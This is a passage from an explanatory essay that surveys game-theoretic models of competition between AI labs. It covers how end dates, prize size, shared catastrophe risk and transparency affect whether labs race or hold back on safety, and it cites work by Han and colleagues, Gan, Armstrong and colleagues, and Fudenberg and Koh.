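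The simple rule that only the expected time matters comes from the logarithmic payoffs. In *Resource Depletion under Technological Uncertainty*, Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1981) studied a resource whose users are waiting for a new technology. They found that, under a wide range of conditions, uncertainty about the technology's arrival date speeds up early depletion when the stock is small and slows it when the stock is large. If safety margins behave the same way, uncertainty would encourage restraint when the margin is large and haste when it is small, which is when haste is more dangerous.

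In the fishery example, whether the end is announced, hidden or random affects how much a rival takes only by changing how much time the rival expects to have left. When players can punish each other, the kind of end also matters because it determines whether a threat of punishment can work.

### When the date is not common knowledge

A hidden end does not protect cooperation if everyone knows the latest date on which it can come. If Normann and Wallace's students played the same race of 1 to 19 rounds using trigger strategies, the chance in round 1 of a second round would be 18/19, or 95 percent, far above the 31 percent threshold. But both students would know that round 19, if they reached it, was the last, so backward induction could start there and run back to round 1, as it does with an announced end. The 50 percent chance of another round after round 18 does not help, since both would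 defect in that round anyway.

Normann and Wallace report that Selten, Mitzkewitz and Uhlich made a similar objection to random ends in laboratory games. They argued that students know an experimenter cannot keep them forever, so every game has some limit from which backward induction can start. A race between AI labs cannot last forever either.

The objection is weaker than it looks, because unraveling requires the players to have common knowledge of the limit, not just for a limit to exist. In *Time to Defect*, Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke (2007) designed a game in which both players know that the end is near but lack common knowledge of the limit. Each player gets a private signal about the number of rounds. The higher signal is the true number, and the lower one is less by a fixed amount. *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012) sets that amount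 at five.

A player with the signal 20 knows that the game will last either 20 or 25 rounds, because the other signal is either 15 or 25. A player with the signal 25 would think that the other player might have 30, and so that the game might last 30 rounds. A player with 30 would consider 35 possible, and so on. Each player therefore knows the latest round in which the game could end, but no such limit is common knowledge. Cooperation almost to the end is then an equilibrium, but so is defection from the start, and the theory does not predict which one the players will reach.

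Larry Samuelson showed in 1987 that cooperation can be an equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma of finite length when players have private information about the number of rounds. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in Repeated Games when the Number of Stages is Not Commonly Known*, showed that very little uncertainty is enough. In his model, the players always know the number of rounds to within a fixed margin, and they almost always know it exactly. Each also knows that the other knows it, and knows that the other knows this, but the chain stops after a number of levels equal to a small fraction of the number of rounds.

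The chain matters because each step of backward induction uses one more level. To defect in the last round, a player only has to know that it is the last. To defect in the round before, the player must also know that the other player knows this, because otherwise the other player might still reward cooperation. If a game has 1,000 rounds and the chain has ten levels, backward induction requires defection in only about the last ten rounds.

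Neyman's theorem is a limited guide to labs' behavior. It covers almost any outcome that gives each player at least what that player could secure alone, so it permits cooperation without predicting it. Milchtaich and Weiss also point out that such a construction needs some chance, however small, that the game will go on for an arbitrarily long time. Cooperation also takes fewer levels of reasoning to unravel in a short race. If two labs have only eight quarterly decisions, their managers could easily reason through all eight.

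Labs may also learn the date at different times. *Three steps ahead* (Heller, 2015) models players who choose how far ahead they can see. A player who looks three steps ahead learns the length of the game three rounds before it ends. If the most short-sighted players in a population look *k* steps ahead, everyone must defect in the last *k* rounds, because by then everyone knows that the end is near and knows that the others know it.

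Heller finds that a contest for ever longer foresight can stop, even though a player who sees one step further than the other can defect first. If players sometimes, but not always, recognize how far the other can see, a population in which some look one step ahead and the rest look three is stable. The short-sighted player loses a little by cooperating for too long, but a far-sighted opponent who recognizes this player will also cooperate for an extra round, which makes up for the loss. If players can nearly always recognize each other's foresight, this balance breaks down and the contest pushes defection earlier. Labs that invest in forecasting their rivals' breakthroughs, and make this known, could set off the same contest.

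### When one lab knows the date and the other does not

A lab that has chosen its launch date knows when that window will close, while its rival can only guess. Suppose holding back lowers a lab's payoff by 1 in each round and raises its rival's by 3. Each lab then gets 2 per round if both hold back and nothing if both race. The rival follows a trigger strategy.

The informed lab then races only in the last round. Racing a round earlier would gain it 1, but it would lose the 3 that it could get from the rival's restraint in the last round. When the lab knows the date secretly, the rival therefore does worse in only one round, getting −1 instead of 2. If the date were common knowledge, both labs would race from the beginning.

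The informed lab's position is harder if the rival may have heard the date too. Salmi proves that restraint can survive for most of a long race even when this is very likely, as long as it is not certain. A rival that has heard the date has reason to keep holding back for a while to look uninformed. As the end approaches, it starts to race with some probability. Each round in which the rival doesn't race therefore makes the informed lab more confident that the rival never heard the date, which gives the informed lab a reason to hold back too.

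With the payoffs above, Salmi's conditions allow full restraint until the last six rounds if the rival has a 90 percent chance of knowing the end date, and until the last ten if the chance is 99 percent. Restraint would fail throughout the race only if the informed lab were extremely sure that the rival knew. However, the expected race must be long, or a rival that doesn't know the date would have no reason to hold back.

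Each lab might know when it will leave the race but not when the other will. If the two dates are independent, trigger strategies work under the same condition as when neither lab knows its own date. In the example, the chance that both labs will still be in the race next round must always be at least one in three. A lab about to leave expects its rival to stay longer, so it holds back to keep the rival cooperating for one more round.

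If a single event is likely to remove both labs, a lab that sees its own end coming expects its rival to see it too. With these payoffs, simple trigger strategies fail once the chance of a shared date reaches 50 percent. The more complicated plan, in which labs sometimes race near the end, can still preserve restraint for most of a long race unless a shared date is certain. Salmi therefore suggests that organizations facing upheaval tell workers privately what will happen to them rather than announce it publicly.

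Leaks could undo this protection. Salmi expects the result to fail if players learn each other's dates as time passes, because cooperation would then break down early. This may happen with launch dates. As customers receive previews and journalists hear of the plans, a date that was secret a year ahead can become close to common knowledge by the final month.

One-sided knowledge of the end date has a different effect when labs cannot punish each other. In the fishery, suppose that one rival always expects ten more periods and takes 1/11 of the stock, or 9 percent, each time. The other knows the true date and expects the first to continue this way. With *k* periods left, it takes 10/(11*k*) of the stock, which is 9 percent with ten periods left, 45 percent with two left and 91 percent in the last. With two periods left, they take 55 percent between them, compared with 67 percent if both had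 known the date. Hiding the date from one rival slows the use of the stock, but the other gets most of what remains.

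## The view that the nearness of the finish and the size of the prize decide

In the models behind this view, a race ends when a lab completes the work. When the finish is near and the prize is large, labs race whether or not anyone knows the exact date.

### A race over a fixed number of steps

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) built a model that several later papers extend. Two labs compete to achieve supremacy in some field of AI, which takes *W* development steps. In each round, each lab either follows safety precautions or ignores them.

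- **Speed:** a safe lab completes one step per round and an unsafe lab completes *s* steps, where *s* is more than 1. An unsafe lab therefore needs only *W*/*s* rounds.
- **Cost:** precautions cost a safe lab *c* per round.
- **Sales:** the market for the labs' current products is worth *b* per round, and the labs share it in proportion to their speed.
- **Prize:** the first lab to complete all the steps wins *B*. If both finish together, they split it.
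- **Disaster:** a lab that is unsafe throughout loses everything it has earned with probability *p*. A lab that is unsafe half the time runs half that risk.
- **Detection:** in each round, the market finds out with probability *q* that an unsafe lab has ignored precautions, and that lab then sells nothing in that round.

Leaving aside the prize and the risk of disaster, each lab's payoff in a single round is:

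| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | *b*/2 − *c* | (1 − *q*)*b*/(*s* + 1) + *qb* − *c* |
| **Unsafe** | (1 − *q*)*sb*/(*s* + 1) | (1 − *q*²)*b*/2 |

The bottom right entry combines two possibilities. An unsafe lab that escapes detection gets half the market if its rival also escapes, and all of it if the rival is caught.

Han and colleagues mostly use *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5. Without detection, two safe labs earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe labs earn 2 each. A lone unsafe lab earns 2.4 and its safe rival 0.6. *Humans Are More Diverse* uses the same four payoffs. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, two unsafe labs earn more per round than two safe ones, because they save the cost of precautions. Only the risk of disaster makes safety worthwhile in this model.

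Each lab follows one of three strategies. It can be always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means that it plays tit-for-tat.

### The same labs in a short race and a long one

Suppose the prize is 10,000, the market never detects unsafe work, and a lab that is always unsafe has a 55 percent chance of disaster. Han and colleagues measure payoffs as averages per round. Two safe labs finish a 100-step race in 100 rounds and split the prize, which adds 50 per round to each lab's payoff. A lone unsafe lab wins the whole prize in about 67 rounds, which adds 150 per round before accounting for the risk of disaster.

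| | Average payoff per round | 100 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two safe labs | *B*/2*W* + 1 | 51 | 1.01 |
| Always unsafe, against always safe | (1 − *p*)(*sB*/*W* + 2.4) | 68.6 | 1.09 |
| Always unsafe, against conditionally safe | (1 − *p*)(*sB*/*W* + about 2) | 68.4 | 0.91 |
| Two unsafe labs | (1 − *p*)(*sB*/2*W* + 2) | 34.7 | 0.90 |
| Always safe, against always unsafe | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
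| Conditionally safe, against always unsafe | about 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

In the short race, an unsafe lab earns more than it would if both labs were safe, whether or not its rival retaliates. In the long race, it earns more against a rival that is always safe (1.09 instead of 1.01) but less against one that retaliates (0.91).

The model has a population of 100 labs that meet in pairs. Rather than calculating equilibria, they tend to copy strategies with higher payoffs and occasionally try something else. One strategy is more likely to displace another if it has the higher average payoff against a rival equally likely to use either. In the short race, always unsafe averages about 52, against 26 for either kind of safe lab. It takes over, although the labs end up with 34.7 each when they could have had 51. In the long race, always unsafe still displaces always safe, but it loses to conditionally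 safe, averaging 0.9 against 1.5.

A race is short when *B*/*W*, the prize per step, is large compared with *b*, the sales per round. The prize per step is 100 in the short race and 0.01 in the long one. In a race of 2,500 steps it is 4, equal to the sales per round. A million-step race for a prize of 100 million would also be short in this sense. Nearness and prize size therefore both act through the prize per step in this model, and a distant finish does not calm a race if the prize is large enough.

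### Why retaliation fails when the finish is near

A conditionally safe lab responds to an unsafe rival one round late. By then the rival is half a step ahead, and since both now move at the same speed, it stays ahead and wins the whole prize. Retaliation only cuts the rival's sales from 2.4 to 2 per round. That loss is trivial when the prize is worth 150 per round, but when the prize is worth 0.015, sales make up nearly all of the rival's payoff.

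Retaliation fails here because a lead of half a step wins the whole prize. If a lead that small won only half the prize, an unsafe lab facing retaliation would earn 34.7 in the short race, well below the 51 it would earn by staying safe, so retaliation would deter it. Labs would have much stronger reasons to be careful in a market where customers barely notice a two-week difference between launches than in one that locks in whoever launches first.

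The payoff matrix also overstates how well the conditionally safe strategy does. A lab that copies an unsafe rival is unsafe for almost the whole race, but its payoff in Han and colleagues' matrix leaves out the resulting risk of disaster. With that risk included, its long-race payoff against an unsafe rival falls from 2 to 0.9. The strategy still wins the comparison, but narrowly, by 0.95 to 0.9.

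A high enough personal risk can make conditional safety work even in a race of a few rounds. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyzes a simplified version of such a race. Always developing unsafely is an equilibrium when the maximum risk of disaster is low or intermediate, but conditional safety becomes the only equilibrium when that risk reaches 90 percent.

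### Where regulation helps and where it harms

In a short race, the prize is so much larger than sales and costs that two thresholds describe the result. Two unsafe labs do better than two safe ones if the risk, *p*, is below 1 − 1/*s*, or 33 percent when *s* is 1.5. But unsafe labs take over whenever the risk is below 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, labs race although all of them would do better by being safe, and Han and colleagues recommend regulation there. Above 78 percent, the risk alone deters labs from skipping safety. Below 33 percent, enforcing safety would leave the labs worse off.

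More competitors widen the range in which regulation helps, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe lab that wins. The upper threshold rises to 88 percent with three labs and 94 percent with five, while the lower threshold stays at 33 percent.

In long races the problem is reversed. Without detection, two safe labs do better than two unsafe ones only if the risk exceeds 50 percent, but conditionally safe labs hold off unsafe ones from 25 percent upward. Between 25 and 50 percent, labs are therefore more cautious than is good for them, and Han and colleagues suggest encouraging risk-taking or monitoring less. Detection matters in a long race because an unsafe lab that is caught loses sales. In a short race, the unsafe lab still collects the prize even if it is certain to be caught, so detection changes little and a regulator would have to limit speed instead.

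The advice to encourage risk is based only on the labs' own payoffs and leaves out people outside the industry. Han and colleagues do test the effect of disasters that also hurt the safe rival. In a short race, this shared harm makes little difference, because a lab that has lost the prize has little else to lose. In a long race, it makes unsafe work more common, because being safe no longer protects a lab.

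The results also assume that every lab is equally likely to compete with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead placed the labs in networks. When each lab competed with four neighbors on a grid, almost nothing changed. When a few labs had many competitors and most had few, unsafe work became much rarer in both short and long races, and there was less need for regulation. A regulator might then influence the whole field through a few well-connected firms.

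### Three labs and the value of a month

Gan changes two features of this kind of race. A head start improves a lab's chance of the prize without guaranteeing it, and a catastrophe at one lab ruins all three. In this version, labs that race reach AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same research share for every lab, at the level that maximizes their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 6 percent.

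The gap comes from how each lab values time. Gan defines the value of a month as how much one more month of delay reduces the total hazard over the whole period. At racing speed, another month of safety research cuts the hazard by 10.8 percent, but another month of exposure to dangerous systems adds 2.6 percent back. The net value is about 8.3 percent, which would lower the probability of catastrophe by roughly two percentage points.

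Each lab counts only its own third of this benefit, or about 2.75 percent. Another month's delay lowers its expected payoff by 0.25 percent because the reward comes later, and by 2.5 percent because falling behind its rivals reduces its odds of winning the prize. These losses also total 2.75 percent, so the lab has no reason to slow down any further. Under a common rule, all three labs slow down together, so nobody's odds of winning change. The whole benefit is then counted, and another month is worthwhile as long as it cuts the hazard by more than 0.25 percent.

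### How much of the rush comes from the prize

Gan separates the two causes by removing one at a time. In the "no contest" case, the prize goes to a random lab regardless of speed. In the "full hazard counted" case, labs still compete for the prize, but each weighs all the danger its own research adds.

| | Share of computing power for capability research | Months to the finish | Probability of catastrophe |
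|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Full hazard counted | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. Removing it second, after the labs count the full hazard, closes 39 percent. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the danger will accept three times as much of it for the same improvement in its odds. Averaged over both orders, removing the contest closes 65 percent of the gap. If racing carried a 25 percent probability of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, that average would fall to 44 percent, and shared danger would explain more of the gap than the prize.

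The size of the prize strongly affects how much computing power racing labs put into capability research. In the baseline, the prize makes up half the value at stake for the industry. If it made up a quarter and a head start mattered as much as before, racing labs would put 8 percent of their computing power into capability research, take 29 months to finish, and face a 49 percent probability of catastrophe. If it made up three quarters, they would put in 95 percent, the most the model allows. Publishing every finding immediately would remove the contest, since no lab could get ahead.

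If the advantage from being first is small enough, competition could even push firms to delay deployment. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that first-mover advantages can make firms deploy AI too early, but that firms may also wait too long because they hope to learn from their rivals' experience.

A nearer finish also makes the labs in Gan's model race harder. They put 33 percent of their computing power into capability research if a race at the baseline research share would take 36 months, 50 percent if it would take 18, and 95 percent if it would take 12 or 9. Delay is less valuable in a shorter race because the same danger is spread over fewer months, so each month of delay exposes the labs to more of it, while safety researchers learn no faster. In Han and colleagues' model, by contrast, a nearer finish has its effect by raising the prize per step.

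### What one lab can achieve alone

If one of the three labs slows to the common rule's pace, the other two cut capability research only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. A voluntary pledge by all three would not hold either, because each could gain by speeding up again. Gan therefore favors a binding limit on speed, which the White House accord of September 2026 does not contain. Even a common rule lowers the risk much less if it can delay the finish by only 12 months. Under the best such rule, the labs reach the finish in 30 months and the probability of catastrophe is 47 percent.

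With three labs, if one slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too when the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would keep without it, and speed up when it is worth less. In Gan's baseline, the prize is worth exactly three times that amount, so the rivals do not react.

These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of what real labs do. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, then sets the reward for a head start at the level that would make this rational. At that level, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The model therefore shows how strong the prize would have to be to explain such a race, but not whether it is that strong.

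When the period is shorter than about 13 months, 50 percent of full speed is not a rational choice for a lab, however strong the contest. With a nine-month period, a lab whose rivals chose 50 percent would do better either by nearly stopping or by going as fast as possible. The contest still rewards speed in these short races, but the calibration's assumption that labs start at 50 percent no longer holds. That assumption also fails if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, because labs would then exceed 50 percent even without a prize for being first.

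### More competitors, and a prize not worth winning

The idea that a bigger gap between winning and losing erodes safety goes back at least to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models a race without rounds. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster. "Enmity" measures how bad a team would consider a rival's victory, from 0 (not bad at all) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

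When all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, safety is 0.25 and the probability of disaster is 75 percent. Hiding the teams' capabilities can protect safety, even without any threat of retaliation. For two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, the average risk is 50 percent if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and 67 percent if everyone knows them all.

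*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses this model to study a pledge by every lab to give away part of the prize if it wins. Suppose the pledge covers half the prize, and labs value the donated half at 80 percent of what it would be worth to them if they had won it themselves. In the example above, effective enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.44, safety rises to 0.45, and the probability of disaster falls from 75 to 55 percent. A smaller gap between the payoffs of winning and losing thus increases safety even when the finish is just as near. The pledge is difficult to enforce, since a lab that won a large enough prize might be powerful enough to break its promise.

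In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. In their model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more into speed and less into safety.

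They also find that once the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value of achieving AGI for a firm turns from positive to negative, yet firms keep racing. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose, for example, that AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it if all goes well, while a catastrophe costs every firm 200 and has a 40 percent probability. The winner can expect 60 − 80 = −20, so each firm would prefer that nobody built it. But if a rival will build it anyway, staying out yields −80, while joining with an even chance of winning yields 30 − 80 = −50, so both firms race. The winner's expected payoff turns negative once the probability of catastrophe passes one third, and each additional firm raises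 that probability.

The critical number of firms also determines whether extra resources raise or lower the risk. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also lower the risk, because they spend part of the increase on safety, but above the critical number the effect reverses. Restricting computing power could therefore raise the risk in an industry with two or three firms and lower it in a crowded one.

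Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about a single lab's restraint. In their model, a firm that can credibly commit to more safety leads its competitors to slow down too, which may leave every firm better off. In Gan's model, rivals may ignore a small slowdown or even exploit it. The models also differ in how competitors enter, since Gan gives each new lab its own computing power. If each lab's research also carries a fixed risk, labs may race less hard once there are more than three, though the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates.

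### When the finish is a date

In all these models, progress determines when the race ends. This assumption fits a technical milestone such as automated AI research, and partly fits a rival's launch, which depends on when the product is ready. It doesn't fit a law, which takes effect on a set date however fast the labs work.

Suppose Han and colleagues' short race ended after exactly 100 rounds, and the prize went to whichever lab was further ahead. An unsafe lab could no longer collect the prize early, so speed would help it only by putting it ahead of its rival. With the same 55 percent risk, two safe labs would still average 51 per round. Two unsafe labs would average 23.4, down from 34.7, and an unsafe lab facing a safe one would average 46, down from 68.6.

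The range in which labs race against their own interest would then run from 2 to 67 percent, instead of 33 to 78. The lower limit falls almost to zero because two labs that both speed up gain only what they save by skipping precautions. Much of the model's case for tolerating unsafe work in a short race therefore does not apply to a dated window.

A known end date also lets a lab gain by being unsafe only in the last round, which none of the three strategies does. At a 55 percent risk, a lab that is unsafe throughout does worse than it would if both labs stayed safe. But if it were unsafe only in the last of 100 rounds, it would finish half a step ahead of a safe rival and take the whole prize, with a 0.55 percent chance of disaster. Its total payoff would be about 10,050 instead of 5,100. Its rival has the same incentive, so each lab would want to turn unsafe a round before the other, until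 both were unsafe from the first round. When the end is random, a lab that falls behind may still have time to catch up, so a single unsafe round is less certain to win.

Almost the same strategy works in the original race. A lab that ignored precautions for the last three steps would complete them in two rounds and win. Knowledge of the end seems unimportant in this model partly because its labs never consider how many steps remain. The labs in Gan's model also choose one research share for the whole period, so they cannot speed up near the end. Although both models can show that labs race harder in a shorter competition, they cannot show whether labs cut safety work in the final weeks.

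If labs did look ahead, a long race would become like a short one as its end date approached. With a prize of 10,000 and sales of 4 per round, the prize per remaining round exceeds sales once fewer than 2,500 rounds are left. If labs knew how much time remained, the retaliation that had kept them careful for most of a million-round race would then no longer keep them careful.

A fixed date also changes the value of a month, because labs that slow down before it arrive with less capable systems but no more months of safety research than if they had raced. The prize gives labs the same incentive to race as before, as long as the lab that is ahead on the date wins it, and each lab still counts only its own share of the danger.

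Labs do not know how many steps remain, so they act on what they believe. Han and colleagues suggest that talk about how close the finish is could strongly influence a race. A lab whose managers think the decisive breakthrough is two years away has the incentives of a short race, even if the breakthrough is twenty years away.

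## The view that shared danger can stop a race without an end date

A race with no end date can still stop if the competitors come to fear a disaster that would ruin them all. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026 the head of Google DeepMind said he thought he would favor a pause if every competitor paused too, and the head of Anthropic agreed. These two labs seem to face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, a term used by some researchers cited in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), each lab wants to hold back if its rival does and to race if its rival races. In their two papers, Fudenberg and Koh work out how much danger it takes to put firms in this position and what the firms must know about each other to stop.

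### The point at which a firm would stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop at the same steady speed until they decide to stop. A firm that stops cannot start again, which Fudenberg and Koh justify by the cost of rebuilding its teams and infrastructure. A stopped firm keeps earning from its existing technology, but earns less if its rival pulls ahead. A disaster can occur only while at least one firm is still developing, and the hazard rate depends on the more advanced firm.

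Suppose a firm assumes that its rival will stay at its present level. A little more development raises all the firm's future profits by some percentage, but carries some probability of losing them all (the hazard rate). The firm should continue only while the percentage gain exceeds that probability.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a year of development improves a firm's product enough to raise profits at a rate of 0.3. A firm a year ahead also takes 73 percent of the market. When two firms are level, the prospect of a larger market share adds 0.5, so the total gain from developing is 0.8 a year. The hazard starts at 0.2 a year, grows at a rate of 0.4 a year, and reaches 0.8 after about three and a half years. This is the ceiling, the furthest the race can go.

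### Why one stop leads to another

If one firm stops at the ceiling, its rival knows that the firm's technology will not advance. The rival then makes the comparison above, finds that more development isn't worth the risk, and stops too. Because the first firm can foresee this, it knows that stopping will end the danger without letting the rival get ahead, so neither firm goes past the ceiling. The firms reach this restraint through backward induction, the same reasoning that destroys restraint when a race has a known end date.

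In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, by contrast, a firm that stays out does not prevent the disaster, because its rivals can still cause it. The models differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see when a rival stops and can respond.

The ceiling is late, however. The hazard rates in the example imply these cumulative risks:

| Stopping point | Years of development | Probability of disaster by then |
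|---|---|---|
| Best joint stop for the two firms | 1.0 | 22% |
| Earliest possible end of the race | 1.9 | 44% |
| Ceiling | 3.5 | 78% |

The firms can't stop together after one year, because each would gain by continuing alone. If one did stop then, the other would develop for another 16 months and take 79 percent of the market. In one equilibrium, both firms race all the way to the ceiling, and although shared danger does stop this race, the disaster has probably happened by then.

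The result also depends on the hazard ending when development ends. If the hazard persists after both firms stop, stopping only prevents it from growing further. The firms then compare the gain from development with the ratio of the yearly increase in the hazard to the sum of the hazard and the discount rate. In the example, that ratio can never exceed 0.4, so two level firms with a gain of 0.8 never reach a stopping point. A hazard that has stopped growing does not restrain them, however severe it is. A higher hazard can even prolong the race, because firms that already expect ruin have little left to lose.

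### Slow news and low trust

Customers notice a launch at once, but rivals may not be able to tell for months whether a lab has stopped training new models or is preparing its next one. *Racing to Ruin* therefore also covers the case where rivals notice a stop only after a random delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped falls behind while the danger continues.

If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a constant hazard of 1 a year (a 63 percent chance of disaster within a year). A firm's own development raises its profits at a rate of 0.5 a year, its rival's development lowers them at a rate of 0.25, and the discount rate is 10 percent. With these numbers, the average delay would have to exceed 15 years. If the hazard were just above 0.5, the lowest level at which both firms would want to stop together, the average delay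 would have to exceed five years.

Shorter delays cause a milder problem. Each firm would like to stop second, so that it can keep developing until it learns that the other has stopped. As a result, the race goes past the ceiling, but not far, because the firm that stops second gains only what it can develop before the news arrives, while both firms lose value for as long as neither stops. In the example, with an average delay of one month, the gain from stopping second roughly equals what each firm loses if both continue for another month. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, when the delay is short enough, the expected overshoot is at most proportional to the delay.

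Doubt about whether the rival will ever stop does more harm than slow news. Suppose each firm thinks the other may keep racing whatever happens. In the same example, measured in years of current profit, racing forever is worth 1.2, stopping alone 0.7, and a joint stop 10. If news travels instantly, a firm does better by stopping first as long as the rival has at least a 5 percent chance of following. If the chance is lower, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

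The required chance is low because the danger in this example is so great that a joint stop is worth many times more than racing. With a hazard of 0.55, the required chance rises to 16 percent. A lab that sees less danger must trust its rival more before it will stop first.

Faster news can make matters worse before it makes them better. Two firms can stop in two ways: both stop at an agreed moment, or one goes first and the other follows. Fast news helps the firm that goes first, since its rival follows sooner. But it undermines the agreed moment, because each firm can cheaply wait to see whether the other has really stopped. If each firm gives the other an 8 percent chance of being willing to stop, the effect of the average delay is:

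- **More than about 28 months:** both stopping at once is an equilibrium, and so is racing forever.
- **Between 7 and 28 months:** every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
- **Less than 7 months:** stopping first pays if the rival would otherwise race on, so two firms that are both willing to stop may do so.

The chance of an endless race falls quickly as the firms trust each other more. If each firm believes there is a 50 percent chance that the other is willing to stop, and the average delay is six months, then two firms that are both willing to stop have at most a 0.7 percent chance of racing forever.

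### Keeping pace with safety research

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models firms that can slow down, pause and speed up again. The danger depends on how far the leader is above a safety threshold that rises at speed *g*, so a pause removes the danger only once the threshold catches up with the leader. Two firms that develop at speed *g* along the threshold face no danger and still make progress.

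Whether this joint pacing pays depends on growth and risk. Let a year of racing raise a firm's own profit at a rate α and lower its rival's at a rate β. If both race, each firm's profit grows at α − β. If both pace, it grows at *g*(α − β). A profit that grows at a constant rate is worth its current yearly level divided by the discount rate, *r*, minus the growth rate. A constant hazard λ has the same effect as raising the discount rate by λ, like the risk of nationalization for the oil company. The values are therefore

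- joint pacing: 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β))
- joint racing: 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if the yearly risk, λ, is at least as large as the growth that the firms give up by pacing, (1 − *g*)(α − β).

If α = 0.5, β = 0.3, *r* = 0.25, and the safety threshold rises at half of racing speed, pacing reduces growth by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 a year, so the hazard must be at least 0.10.

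A second cutoff for the hazard determines whether racing can also be an equilibrium. Consider a firm that is slightly ahead, exactly at the threshold, with a rival that always races. If the leader slows to speed *g*, both firms stay out of danger until the rival catches up, but the leader's profit grows more slowly. It gives up (1 − *g*)α, or 0.25 a year. If the hazard is higher than that, the leader would rather slow down for a while even though its rival keeps racing, so always racing is no longer an equilibrium.

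Fudenberg and Koh prove that these two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions. Values in the table are in years of current profit.

| Hazard per year | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Which plans are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.0 | 6.7 | Only racing |
| 0.15 | 5.0 | 6.7 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.30 | 2.9 | 6.7 | Only pacing |

In the first row, no threat can make permanent pacing work, because a firm that races from a level start gets at least 10 whatever its rival does. Even a hazard that is low by this standard is alarming. At 0.05 a year, the probability of disaster within ten years is 39 percent, and if both firms race forever, disaster is certain to happen eventually.

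In the middle row, both firms prefer pacing, but racing remains an equilibrium because a firm that slows down alone gets a short period of safety and loses its lead.

If the danger grows as the firms move further above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the growing danger. The cutoffs stay the same. Patient firms have a higher effective hazard because they give more weight to the later, more dangerous years.

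Faster safety research also favors restraint. If the threshold rose at 80 percent of racing speed, the cutoffs would fall to 0.04 and 0.10. Pacing would become possible at a hazard of 0.05, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium at 0.15. A lab that speeds up safety research therefore reduces what its rival loses by holding back. But the firms in this model don't choose how much to spend on safety, so the model can't be used to tell whether each would wait for the other to pay for the research.

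Labs that have already used up much of their safety margin may be less willing to restore it. In the middle row, two evenly matched firms above the threshold will pause only if safety can catch up within about 15 months. If it would take longer, they keep racing, because a pause would slow their growth while the danger continued. At a hazard of 0.30, they would accept a pause of up to 34 months.

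### Hidden progress inside the labs

In the simplest pacing equilibrium, a firm that falls behind races until it catches up, so a firm that breaks away soon has a racing rival. This happens even though neither firm keeps a record of past behavior. Fudenberg and Koh show that, below the upper cutoff, a grim trigger can sustain pacing under the same condition.

Either way, the rival has to see the departure. Labs use new models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. A firm can race unseen during the lag and build a lead that its rival can't close later. In the example, pacing survives only if the lag is no longer than this:

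| Hazard per year | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.11 | 5 months |
| 0.15 | 28 months |
| 0.20 | 5.9 years |

Pacing can be an equilibrium at any lag if the danger is 0.25 or more, but it can't be one if the danger is below 0.10, even with the shortest lag. Transparency therefore matters most when the danger is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example by having evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, work inside their labs. Openness makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because both firms racing is still an equilibrium however long or short the lag. The calculation treats a model as harmless until it is released. If internal use is dangerous too, a firm that races in secret also exposes its rival to a risk the rival can't see.

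Openness has the opposite effect in the one-shot race model that Bova and colleagues build on, because teams in that model can use the information to cut corners on safety but not to respond to a rival's later move.

### Users who bring on the end themselves

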